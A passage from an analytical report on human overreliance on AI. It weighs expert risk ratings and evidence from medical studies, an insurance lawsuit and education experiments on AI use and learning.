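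Overreliance ranked twentieth, but the experts still gave all 24 risks at least a 5 per cent chance of causing catastrophe by 2030, even if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions. Catastrophe here means something like a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or the worldwide collapse of democracy. It is hard to see how overreliance alone could do that in five years, and Saeri and colleagues caution that the figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated forecasts. Specialists also tend to give extreme events much higher probabilities than people with proven forecasting records do.

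The ranks may also exaggerate the differences between risks. The five risks rated most severe have average scores between 3.44 and 3.49, so a small change in a few experts' answers could reorder them. An organisation planning for these risks would do better to consider which harms it could cause than to ignore a risk because it ranked twentieth.

### How far to trust the ratings

Specialists who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do. Of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers tracked, 163 (20 per cent) completed the survey. Others volunteered through a public form. Worried volunteers would probably raise all the ratings, which matters less for comparing sectors than for judging how serious the risks are.

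A more important weakness for the sector comparison is that the panel's expertise was in AI risks, and the researchers did not require anyone to know the sectors. An expert on overreliance may have rated hospitals, banks and welfare offices without ever having worked in one. Only 12 of the experts who described their employer worked in government. The panel may therefore have judged some sectors by their public image or by cases in the news.

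The panel probably knew finance better than most other sectors, since it included people who manage AI risk at financial companies. Experts who know a sector's weaknesses in detail can think of more ways for it to fail, so a panel with as many nurses and teachers as finance specialists might have ranked the sectors differently. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study. Saeri and colleagues report that the bank reviewed the design but did not influence how they collected, analysed or reported the data, and nothing suggests that it raised finance's ranking.

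The panel was also regionally unbalanced, as about 79 per cent of those who gave their location lived in North America or Europe. Its rating for "health care" therefore mainly reflects well-equipped hospitals, where a doctor who distrusts an AI system can often ask a colleague. In a rural clinic with no specialist, the AI system's advice may be the only advice available. Relying on it there could be more dangerous than in a hospital, or much better than having no advice.

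The sectors are also very broad. Information combines newspapers with data centres, and the accommodation sector combines hotels with churches and charities. One panelist objected to the accommodation sector's low rating for disinformation because the sector includes civil society groups, which false stories can badly harm. Law has no single rating, because law firms belong to professional services and courts to public administration. A housing benefit office could fit under public administration, which includes agencies that manage social services, or under health care and social assistance, which includes welfare services.

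An organisation can avoid many of these problems by rating its own tasks, with separate scores for exposure and sensitivity. The housing office might give the model that scores claims a 5 for exposure, because officers see its score on every claim. It might also give the model a 5 for sensitivity, because someone whose benefit is wrongly stopped can lose her home. The software that drafts minutes of staff meetings might get a 4 for exposure and a 1 for sensitivity. The sector's rating would be the same for both, but only the scoring model needs urgent attention.

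### Other surveys and incident reports

In an earlier survey, *The Future of Human Agency* (2023), the Pew Research Center and Elon University asked 540 technology experts whether AI systems in 2035 would let people easily control most of the technology-aided decisions that matter in their lives. 56 per cent said no and 44 per cent said yes. The experts answered in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and they too had chosen to take part. The survey did not compare sectors, so a hospital or a school cannot use the result to judge its own position.

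Reports of actual harm would help check these expert opinions, but most harmful incidents go unreported, according to slides published by NIST, the US standards agency. The slides sort reports from the AI Incident Database into the same MIT risk categories that the Delphi panel used.

Underreporting almost certainly affects some sectors more than others. When a lawyer cites a case that a chatbot invented, the opposing side has a reason to look it up, and the judge may rebuke the lawyer in a public ruling. A welfare claimant who doesn't know that AI summarised her file can't expose a mistake in the same way. A count of incidents could therefore make courts look more prone to overreliance than welfare offices because courts are better at catching it.

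Loss of agency is even less likely to appear in such a count. Incident databases record events, such as a wrongful arrest. When a public body gradually stops reading appeals properly, or its staff forget how to work without the software, there is often no single event to record. To compare sectors on these risks, researchers have to go into hospitals, schools and government offices and observe what people do with the AI's advice.

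## Health care

People can use AI at any point in a medical decision, from the patient's first worry to the insurer's payment. The patient might rely on it too much at first, then a nurse or doctor, and later a reviewer at the insurance company. At every step, the patient can lose a say in the decision, often without knowing that anyone used AI.

### Patients who ask a chatbot

*The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reports more than 50 million health-related sessions a day on Microsoft's consumer products, which include the Bing search engine as well as the Copilot chatbot. A patient who asks a chatbot about a symptom is both its user and the person affected by its answer. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that a wrong suggestion could lead the patient to an unsafe treatment.

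A patient who asks an AI about his symptoms is badly placed to catch its errors. He can't run a blood test, and he has to choose which symptoms to mention before he knows which ones matter. A man who describes heartburn and leaves out the ache in his arm may get sensible advice about heartburn. In Marcoccia's experiments on film details, access to AI made people much less willing to say "I don't know". A similar effect could be dangerous in health care, because someone who feels sure his chest pain is heartburn may be less likely to call a doctor than someone who is unsure.

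A chatbot can also give a patient more say in his care by explaining a discharge letter or helping him prepare questions for a short appointment. If it tells him to go to hospital and he stays at home, he has made a mistake too. Whether he should have asked it depends on the alternative, which may be seeing a doctor that afternoon or waiting three weeks. He would clearly lose agency if a clinic required him to use the chatbot to get an appointment, because a wrong answer would also keep him from the person who could correct it.

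### Triage

Emergency staff have to decide who needs help first, with little time and information. Researchers gave an OpenAI model the histories and medical profiles of emergency patients, and it reached a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67 per cent of cases, compared with 55 per cent for physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). In Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026), David Reich, chief clinical officer of the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, called such a system "possibly ready for prime time" but said nobody yet knew how to fit it into clinical work to improve care.

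The model worked from text alone, while clinicians also respond to images, sounds and a patient's manner. A triage nurse who stopped looking at a patient because the system had already ranked him would miss information the system never had, such as his grey skin or the way he holds his stomach. Her observations can be useful even if the model is better than she is at interpreting the notes. The patient rarely learns why others go ahead of him. If he gets worse while he waits, he depends on a member of staff who will listen and can change the order.

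### Reading images

A specialist who reads scans or tissue samples can check the AI's answer against the image. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists read lung samples both with and without AI. They did worse with AI in 32 of 5,264 readings, and in 12 of those 32 they adopted the AI's mistake.

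The pathologists adopted the AI's mistake in those 12 cases, which are only 0.2 per cent of all readings but a tenth of the 120 that the AI got wrong. They would probably have got some of the 120 wrong without the AI, so it probably cost them more than a tenth of the right answers they would otherwise have given in those readings. The overall figure is low more because the model is accurate than because the pathologists caught its mistakes, and it could rise if a hospital used the model on unfamiliar kinds of sample.

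The results were worse in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), where medical experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples and could revise their estimates after seeing an AI's. The researchers checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of a 25 per cent threshold. The experts followed the AI across the threshold in only 67 of 560 assessments. Of these switches, 29 corrected a wrong judgment and 38 replaced a right judgment with a wrong one. Time pressure did not make the harmful switches more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting estimates less accurate.

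Showing clinicians how an AI reached its answer may not prevent overreliance. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

Patients rarely meet the pathologist who reads their samples, so they have no chance to mention that something doesn't fit. They can ask for a second opinion at another hospital, but this protects them less if both hospitals use the same software. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that shared systems can spread one failure across many institutions.

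### Do doctors lose the skill?

Doctors who get used to AI may become worse at working without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) tests for this effect at four Polish clinics that began using AI in late 2021 to spot polyps during colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. The researchers measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which a doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancer.

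The clinics were in a trial that switched the AI on or off depending on the date, so Budzyń and colleagues could compare examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with those done on AI-free days in the three months afterwards. The detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations to 22.4 per cent of 648. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex hardly changed the result. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of almost 28 years' experience.

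The main objection is that the study was observational. The trial randomised the days on which doctors used AI, but not whether examinations took place before or after AI was introduced, and the study included no clinics that never used AI. Poland also suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, during the study period, so the clinics took more patients off their waiting lists. Their examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. Doctors with almost twice the work may hurry, and Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

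The fall also varied widely between doctors and clinics. The detection rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent among the five female doctors. Among the 14 male doctors it fell from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent, which could easily be due to chance. The clinic with the highest starting rate, 39.7 per cent, had the largest drop, as would be expected if its first few months had merely been unusually good. The doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, so the loss seems to have been mainly in less advanced growths.

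In a letter under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call the deskilling interpretation "intuitive yet incomplete". They argue that a doctor with a reliable detector may spend less effort scanning each frame and more on exposing the whole bowel wall. They consider this shift safe only if hospitals preserve the skills needed when the AI fails. In the reply printed with this letter, the Polish researchers call their work "hypothesis-generating" and say trials must still establish whether the effect is real.

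Three months is a short time to lose an ability built over decades, so the doctors may instead have searched less hard. Budzyń and colleagues suspect this, citing an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy with AI. Reduced effort should recover soon after a clinic removes the AI, whereas a lost ability would need retraining. The Polish data cannot separate the two explanations, because the doctors kept alternating between days with AI and days without it.

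Another research group reported in February 2026 that detection had not declined with AI-supported colonoscopy. It found no evidence of deskilling but called for large, long-term studies. Deskilling among experienced doctors is a plausible risk, but the evidence so far is mixed. Researchers know even less about trainees, who might never acquire the skill. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), which describes a pilot exercise for second-year medical students, notes that there is little research on automation bias at that stage.

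If the Polish result is real, a trial that compares AI days with AI-free days may also exaggerate the AI's benefit, because the AI has lowered the rate at which doctors find adenomas without it. On AI days, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations. That was more often than without AI in the same months, but no more often than before the AI arrived. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre took the study to mean that AI still spots more cancers overall, which fits the comparison within those months but not the comparison with the earlier period.

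### Doctors given wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

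Doctors who received error-free advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received the flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5 per cent of the first group's cases and 76.1 per cent of the second group's. If the errors lowered accuracy only in the cases where the researchers had planted them, the second group still got about 62 per cent of those cases right.

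The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether an assistant that errs half the time is worse than none. It also had no untrained doctors, so it cannot show how much the course helped. The course may have helped a good deal, but it clearly did not fully protect the doctors from the assistant's errors.

A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, again used six cases and three planted errors, this time with ChatGPT-5.1 and 72 doctors trained in AI. Half the doctors also saw the chatbot's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9 points. Planted errors may be unusually easy for other models to catch because ChatGPT did not make them itself. Models that learned from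 similar material could share a real mistake, in which case the light would be green despite the error.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 dermatology doctors 16 questions each. The doctors answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with links to guidelines, textbooks and case reports, and judged whether these sources supported the answer. The AI's errors were its own rather than planted by the researchers. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8 per cent alone to 82.6 per cent with the AI. Only one of the 46 did worse with the AI.

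Because the doctors had given first answers, the study shows both kinds of error:

| | Doctor followed the AI | Doctor kept own answer or chose another |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, doctor wrong at first | 110 | 61 |
| AI wrong, doctor right at first | 17 | 31 |

The doctors rejected good advice from the AI 61 times and accepted bad advice from it 17 times. A hospital that counted only the 17 cases of accepting bad advice might tell its doctors to trust the AI less, and lose some of the 110 corrections.

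The sources helped the doctors when the AI was right and misled them when it was wrong. Doctors gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when they thought a source supported the AI's wrong answer, and in 2 of 25 cases when they saw no such support. Chanda and colleagues did not vary the sources at random, so some doctors may have judged a source supportive because the AI's answer had already convinced them. Even so, a doctor who checks the reference and finds that it seems to support the answer can still be wrong.

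The study used a fairly weak model, Llama 4 Scout. On a larger set of dermatology questions, the same system built on GPT-5 got 93 per cent right. Doctors using a better model have fewer wrong answers to accept, but each correct answer they reject is a more serious loss.

### When the AI is usually better

In a study Microsoft published in *Science* on 22 October 2026, the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, was right in 83 per cent of very hard simulated cases, compared with 36 per cent for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the AI was right in 80 per cent of more typical emergency cases and the physicians in 47 per cent.

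*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the test, built from 304 cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The doctor or AI starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions, orders tests and commits to a diagnosis. A language model with the full case file releases findings only on request. Another model scores the diagnosis from 1 to 5. The researchers accept a 4 or 5, reasoning that any remaining inaccuracy would hardly change the patient's treatment.

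Suppose that the doctors and the AI make their mistakes independently of each other. Out of 100 cases, Microsoft's results would then break down roughly like this:

| Who is right | Very hard cases | More typical emergency cases |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 30 | 38 |
| Only the AI | 53 | 42 |
| Only the doctor | 6 | 9 |
| Neither | 11 | 11 |

On the very hard cases, a doctor who always accepted the AI's answer would be wrong 17 times, and would have been right on her own in only six of those. If she always kept her own answer, she would gain those six correct diagnoses but lose 53. Ignoring the AI would be better only if accepting a wrong diagnosis did almost nine times as much harm as rejecting a correct one. For the emergency cases, it would have to do between four and five times as much. The true overlap between the doctor's errors and the AI's may differ, but the AI would still diagnose 47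 more of the very hard cases correctly than the doctor.

Accepting a wrong AI diagnosis and rejecting a correct one do not always cause equal harm. If the AI misidentifies an infection as an autoimmune disease, a doctor who accepts the diagnosis may prescribe drugs that suppress the patient's immune system. If it correctly flags a possible slow blood infection and she dismisses the warning, the patient may go home and die. A death in the second case would be harder to trace to the doctor's misjudgment of how much to rely on the AI.

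A doctor who is right in 36 per cent of such cases can't protect the patient by trusting her own opinion over the AI's. She relies too much on the AI if she skips a check that could have exposed its mistake, such as a confirming test before a dangerous treatment or a question about a drug missing from the record. If no such check exists and the patient can't wait, following the AI may be the best decision available, even when it turns out to be wrong.

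This reasoning holds only where the AI is better, and a simulation is limited evidence of that. Every case in Nori's test had a diagnosis notable enough to be published in a medical journal. Most people who visit a family doctor have something minor, or nothing that needs treatment, so the test cannot show how often the AI would send them for needless scans.

The simulated patients were also unusually helpful. The model with the case file answered in clinical language, while real patients forget, ramble and hide things, so the doctors could not use their skill at drawing out a frightened person. When somebody ordered a test that the published case did not mention, the model made up a plausible result. It seems to have done this well, since physicians who reviewed 508 of its replies found problems with only eight.

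The physicians compared with Microsoft's diagnostic system were a weaker benchmark than a good hospital would be. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) points out that they were not specialists working together on difficult cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the study did not establish any effect on patients' health, and that a hospital study is planned. Microsoft's result gives doctors good reason to consult the system when they are stuck on an unusual case, but much less reason to let it run an ordinary clinic.

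Comparing doctors with AI also doesn't show how well doctors would do with its help. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that doctors with access to GPT-4 did not reason significantly better than doctors with conventional resources, although GPT-4 alone did well. GPT-4 is now old, and *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses, whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own. Even with this help, the doctors did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

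### Treatment

Patients with the same disease can need different treatments. *AI Consilium* summarises a trial in which doctors with GPT-4 scored higher on decisions about patients' care than doctors without it, but took longer. The doctors with GPT-4 may have taken longer because they weighed its advice instead of copying it.

A doctor can correctly judge an AI's medical advice and still take a choice away from the patient. For example, an 80-year-old with a slow-growing cancer may prefer to avoid surgery even if it would add a year to his life. If the AI ranks treatments by expected survival and the doctor presents the top one as "the treatment", the patient can refuse it but may never hear about the option he would have chosen. The doctor relied on the AI appropriately for the prognosis but too much for the decision, because ranking treatments by survival already involves a judgment about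 what the patient should value.

### Payment

An insurer can override earlier decisions about a patient's care by declining to pay. The best-known case concerns nH Predict, an algorithm that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. In November 2023, the estate of Gene B. Lokken and other plaintiffs sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota, alleging that it used the algorithm to deny care to older people in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the US public insurance scheme. Payerchin's *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients' health insurance coverage, lawsuit says* (2023) reported that the class action could involve thousands of people in 21 states.

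The two sides disagree about who made the decisions. According to the complaint, the company relied on the algorithm in place of doctors' judgment and disciplined employees who departed from the algorithm's estimates. UnitedHealth says the tool does not make coverage decisions, which follow Medicare's criteria, and only helps staff, families and care providers plan. If the complaint is right, reviewers had the formal power to override an estimate but risked discipline for using it.

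They also dispute how often the algorithm was wrong. Posts that circulated in September 2026 gave it a "90% error rate". In the complaint, this figure is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and the complaint also says that only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders appeal. If 10,000 people were denied care and 20 appealed, 18 successful appeals would reveal little about the other 9,980 denials, since people with the strongest cases may be the most likely to appeal. But if even a tenth of those other denials were wrong, about 1,000 people would have lost care they were entitled to without contesting it.

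In February 2025, the judge dismissed several claims but let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith proceed. The contract claim rests on members' plan documents stating that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. Potter (2026) reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* that the plaintiffs have since forced the company to hand over internal information. As of his 29 September 2026 account, no court had decided whether the allegations were true.

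Patients who are denied care may be old, ill and about to leave hospital. They have to find out that they can appeal, file the appeal, and either pay for the nursing home in the meantime or go without it.

### Does health care deserve its high rating?

The experiments support the experts' rating of 4 out of 5 for overreliance. Trained doctors followed wrong AI advice often enough to lower their scores, and a wrong diagnosis can kill. But most of the experiments used written cases and AI advice that was wrong unusually often, so they do not show how many patients are harmed. The rating also does not cover underreliance. In Chanda's study, doctors rejected good advice more than three times as often as they accepted bad advice, so a hospital that kept AI from its doctors because of this rating could harm more patients than it protected.

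The clearest evidence of loss of agency comes from a lawsuit that is still undecided. The survey classed insurers under finance, so a hospital could have a low score for loss of agency even while its patients lose their say to insurers.

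## Education

A correct diagnosis helps a patient whether a doctor or an AI reached it, but schoolwork is meant to build the pupil's own ability, which a correct answer from an AI may not do. A teacher sets twenty equations so that her pupils learn to solve equations, and a pupil who copies all the answers from a chatbot hands in perfect homework without getting any better at it.

This changes what counts as overreliance. In most work, accepting correct advice from an AI is appropriate, but a pupil who does so may be relying on the AI when she should do without it. Researchers therefore have to measure pupils' performance with and without the tool.

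### The Turkish mathematics experiment

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025, reports a study in a large Turkish high school. In autumn 2023, nearly 1,000 pupils in grades 9 to 11 had four 90-minute sessions covering about 15 per cent of the term's mathematics. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic on the board, and then the pupils worked on practice problems before sitting a closed-book exam without help. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and the practice and the exam both counted towards pupils' grades.

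The researchers assigned whole classes to three groups, which differed only in the practice part:

- The control group had its textbook and course notes.
- The "GPT Base" group also had a chatbot built on GPT-4, which worked much like ChatGPT.
- The "GPT Tutor" group had the same chatbot with different hidden instructions. These told it to give hints and never the full solution. They also contained the correct solution to each problem and the mistakes that teachers expected pupils to make.

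The control group's scores in the table are averages, and the other two groups' scores are those averages plus the estimated effect of each group's chatbot.

| Score out of 100 | Control | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 28 | 42 | 65 |
| Exam without AI | 32 | 27 | 32 |

Compared with the control group, pupils with GPT Base scored 48 per cent higher in practice and 17 per cent lower in the exam. Pupils with GPT Tutor scored 127 per cent higher in practice and about the same in the exam. The GPT Base group's exam loss was modest, at 5.4 points or about a fifth of a standard deviation, but it was on material the pupils had practised minutes earlier.

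Bastani and colleagues considered two explanations for why pupils who had practised with the chatbot GPT Base did worse on a later exam. GPT Base might have taught pupils its mistakes, since it was right only 51 per cent of the time when asked "What is the answer?" Or pupils might have copied its answers without learning the method. If mistakes were to blame, pupils should have done worst on exam problems that resembled the practice problems GPT Base got wrong. Its reasoning errors, by far the most common kind, had no detectable effect of this sort, although its arithmetic errors may have had a small one.

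The pupils' messages also suggested copying. Pupils with GPT Base most often just asked for the answer. Pupils with GPT Tutor sent more messages, and over the four sessions they increasingly asked for help with a step or shared their own attempts.

The hints probably worked better because they left pupils some of the work. But GPT Tutor had both the hints and the teachers' solutions, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. A fourth group, using a chatbot that gave pupils the correct solutions, could have separated the two effects. Today's models are close to such a chatbot because they rarely get school algebra wrong. Pupils who copy from them will get better homework marks than the GPT Base group did, but the Turkish results give no reason to expect them to learn more.

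Even GPT Tutor did not teach pupils more than a textbook did. Its effect on exam scores was plausibly between three points lower and two points higher. Yet pupils who used it believed it had improved their exam results, and those who used GPT Base did not notice that they had learned less. A school that judged the two chatbots by practice marks and pupils' opinions would have concluded that both helped pupils learn.

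### Trials in which AI helped people learn

Other randomised studies found that AI improved learning. In a 2024 study, *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, 274 adults recruited online worked on algebra and statistics problems. Learning gains were 17 per cent for those who saw ChatGPT's hints and 1.85 per cent for those who had no help. Gains from hints written by human tutors did not differ significantly from gains from ChatGPT's. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) cites an experiment by Kestin and colleagues in which university physics students learned more from a purpose-built AI tutor than from active learning in class.

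The studies' different comparison groups explain part of the contrast with Turkey. People without hints in the 2024 study had no help, while the Turkish control group had a textbook and notes and had just heard a lesson. Some pupils would realistically get very little teaching without AI. The Taliban bar girls and women in Afghanistan from education beyond primary school. *What Brookings Gets Right About AI in Schools* (2026), a teacher's essay, describes a school there that has used AI to digitise its curriculum and sends lessons by WhatsApp. Pupils with so little other teaching could learn a great deal from a chatbot, even if well-taught pupils would do better without it.

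*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a British trial in which human tutors on a mathematics platform reviewed messages drafted by LearnLM, a Google model designed for teaching, before pupils saw them. The tutors approved the vast majority of the drafts without edits. The early results were good, but the trial did not measure long-term learning, and the approval rate alone does not show how closely the tutors read the drafts.

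An ordinary chatbot can also help students learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay, with or without access to AI. Students with access did better on a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, and kept a smaller advantage a week later. They had spent less time writing and more time reading and searching for information. The gain lasted among students who used AI as a tutor but faded among those who had it write for them.

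Liu and colleagues found a similar split in their second experiment on fractions. Of the participants who had AI, 61 per cent said they had mainly asked it for answers. When they later worked alone, they solved 65 per cent of the problems, compared with 76 per cent for those who had asked for hints and 77 per cent for the control group. They also gave up more easily, skipping 13 per cent of the problems, while the other two groups skipped 5 and 7 per cent.

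All these groups had started with similar scores, but participants chose how to use the AI, as in the programming trial. The Turkish experiment is stronger evidence on this point because its pupils did not choose their chatbot.

AI sometimes improves performance while leaving learning roughly unchanged. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people who played a board game with AI help finished with an average of 27 discs out of 64, compared with 22 for people without it. The AI-assisted players had no reliable advantage in later rounds without help, and those who had done best with the AI tended to do worse alone. Results on retention conflict. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by Barcaui in which undergraduates who had used AI for coursework showed lasting losses, whereas Contractor and Reyes found a lasting gain.

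### Homework over two years

Short trials cannot show how years of AI use affect pupils. In *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) followed 26,811 Chinese secondary pupils for 30 months, during which most of them started using AI. They compared the change in pupils' results after starting to use AI with the change among pupils who had not started. Homework scores rose by 18 per cent and homework took 30 per cent less time, but scores in monthly closed-book exams fell by 20 per cent within six months. Scores also fell by 24 per cent in the high-school entrance exam and 18 per cent in the college entrance exam, and these losses took about two years to appear in full.

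Most of the losses occurred among the roughly 80 per cent of AI users who did their homework exceptionally fast and got high marks for it, which suggests that they copied it. According to Strömberg and colleagues, users who spent as long on homework as non-users lost little. The Decoder reports losses of about 5 per cent among pupils who used AI for up to an hour a week and 30 per cent among those who used it for five hours or more.

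*The 50 Percent Problem*, a fiercely critical commentary on AI in schools, recounts a dispute about these results. Blake Richards, a researcher at Google, argued that AI users do at least as well as other pupils after controlling for study time. The commentary replies that this control removes the effect in question, because AI harms pupils by letting them skip studying. Richards may be right about pupils who keep working as hard as before, but most of the pupils in these results did not. A school deciding what to allow at home, where nobody is watching, needs to know what its pupils will actually do.

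The study was not randomised, so some of the loss may have another cause. A pupil who is losing interest in school may start copying from AI and would have done worse in exams anyway. The commentary also reports a surprisingly large fall in monthly exam scores of 1.4 standard deviations, about seven times the effect in Turkey. Two years without doing homework could plausibly do far more harm than four sessions with a chatbot, but other researchers should replicate the result before schools rely on the exact figure. The estimated loss also shrank over time, from around 25 per cent in early 2023 to around 16 per cent by June 2025.

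Another observational study found similar results using data from a commercial mathematics platform. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) covers nearly three years after ChatGPT's release and finds that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on problems and what they learned from them. Stanford SCALE's *AI is in nearly every classroom* reports that a review of more than 800 studies of AI in schools found only 20 high-quality ones that could establish an effect on learning.

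### "Your Brain on ChatGPT"

*Your Brain on ChatGPT*, a 2025 preprint by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab, is far better known than most of these studies, but it is weaker evidence. The researchers asked 54 adults from universities in the Boston area to write short essays while headsets recorded their electrical brain activity. A third of them used ChatGPT, a third a search engine and a third neither. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions. After the first session, 15 of its 18 members could not correctly quote a sentence from their own essay, compared with two of 18 in each of the other groups.

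These measurements suggest that people do less mental work when ChatGPT writes for them, and remember less of the text. Neither finding is surprising or shows lasting harm. People using a calculator would probably also show less brain activity than people doing long division, and this would not harm their brains.

Evidence about lasting effects could come only from a fourth session, in which people who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and people who had used neither tool wrote with ChatGPT. Only 18 people returned, nine in each group. The researchers did not test whether anyone had become worse at reasoning or learning, and none of the participants was a child. Liu and colleagues count the experiment among those limited by small samples.

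Writers on education have nevertheless drawn broad conclusions from Kosmyna and colleagues' experiment. Brookings' *Is it time to measure cognitive stunting?* (2026), a commentary about children, appears to cite the experiment when it says that essays written with ChatGPT reflected "increased vulnerability to manipulation", which the experiment did not measure.

### The Brookings study

The same think tank, Brookings, produced the most widely discussed assessment of AI in schools. *A new direction for students in an AI world* concludes that the risks of generative AI in children's education currently "overshadow its benefits". Burns, Winthrop and colleagues focused on children under 18 and conducted a premortem, in which people imagine how something might fail before it has done so. They consulted 505 people in 50 countries, including students, parents, teachers and technologists, reviewed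 more than 400 studies, and held Delphi panels with 21 education leaders and AI specialists.

They base their conclusion on the argument that the risks are different in kind, not on a total of measured harms and benefits. The risks damage abilities and relationships that, they argue, children need before they can benefit from AI at all. For example, a pupil who no longer trusts her teacher will gain less from an AI tool that the teacher has carefully built into a lesson.

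The study describes dependence as a loop in which pupils hand a task to AI, get a good grade for less effort, and so hand over more. One teacher told the researchers, "We are completely addicted." According to AVID Open Access's summary of the study, pupils may also lose confidence and come to feel that their own work won't be good enough without AI.

The Chinese data fit the first half of this loop, since pupils who used AI got better homework marks in less time. Lost confidence is harder to document. Times Higher Education reported that in a survey of 1,055 British students by the higher education site Wonkhe (2026), 47 per cent worried that their grades did not fully reflect what they knew, and 38 per cent admitted sometimes submitting work they couldn't fully explain because they had used AI. These students doubted what they had learned, which is similar to losing confidence but not the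 same.

The study called the result of the loop "cognitive decline". The later Brookings commentary rejects that term because children may never have had the skills to lose. It prefers "cognitive stunting" and proposes that governments look into tracking it, as paediatricians track height, although there is no agreement yet on what to measure.

The study's main weakness is its treatment of evidence. Penuel (2026), in *NEPC Review*, finds that the study does not systematically weigh evidence by quality or type. An interview, a small experiment and a large trial can therefore all seem to support a claim equally well. A premortem also focuses on failure, so it tends to produce a longer and more vivid list of risks than of benefits. Brookings itself acknowledges that rigorous long-term evidence on AI and students is scarce.

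The most quoted Brookings figure is that 65 per cent of students named damage to students' thinking as the primary risk, compared with 18 per cent of experts. *What Brookings Gets Right About AI in Schools* concludes from this that students know best what AI does to learning. But the student figure rests on only 68 students, and the Turkish pupils, whose exam results the researchers could check, did not notice that they had learned less.

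### Grades, lesson plans and accusations

Teachers can also overrely on AI, which affects their pupils. In a Brookings survey of 303 teachers in the United States and India, only 3 per cent said they did not use AI. Teachers mostly used it to save time on tasks such as grading, lesson plans and emails to parents. This can increase teachers' agency by giving them more time for pupils who are struggling. One teacher's essay cites a British study in which ChatGPT cut planning time by 31 per cent without lowering quality.

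The benefit of AI lesson materials depends on teachers continuing to check them. Fournier and Łodzikowski (2026) warn in *Addressing the Reality Gap* that these materials can be shallow or biased and can contain invented citations, so teachers should not use them unedited. Fournier works for an education technology company, which makes the warning more notable.

Automated grading can also leave teachers knowing less about their pupils' work, even when every grade is fair. A teacher who approves thirty suggested grades does not find out which pupils have misunderstood the French Revolution, as he would by marking the essays himself. When a pupil asks why she got a C, he may have no answer beyond the software's. Students in the Brookings study accepted that teachers might plan lessons with AI but disliked getting AI feedback and grades, which made them feel they were not worth the teacher's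 time.

Software can also wrongly flag pupils' work as cheating. In a survey cited by Fournier and Łodzikowski, about half of American students worried about false accusations of using AI. Even an accurate detector gives them some reason to worry. If it wrongly flags one honest essay in 100, and its mistakes are random, a pupil who writes 40 honest essays a year has about a one-in-three chance of being falsely flagged at least once. Her risk would be higher still if her writing style tended to trigger the software.

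In May 2023, an instructor at Texas A&M University–Commerce pasted his students' essays into ChatGPT and asked whether it had written them. He withheld grades because of its answers, although ChatGPT could not recognise its own writing and readily misidentified human writing as its own. The university later cleared several students and said that nobody had failed the class over the matter. One student admitted using ChatGPT.

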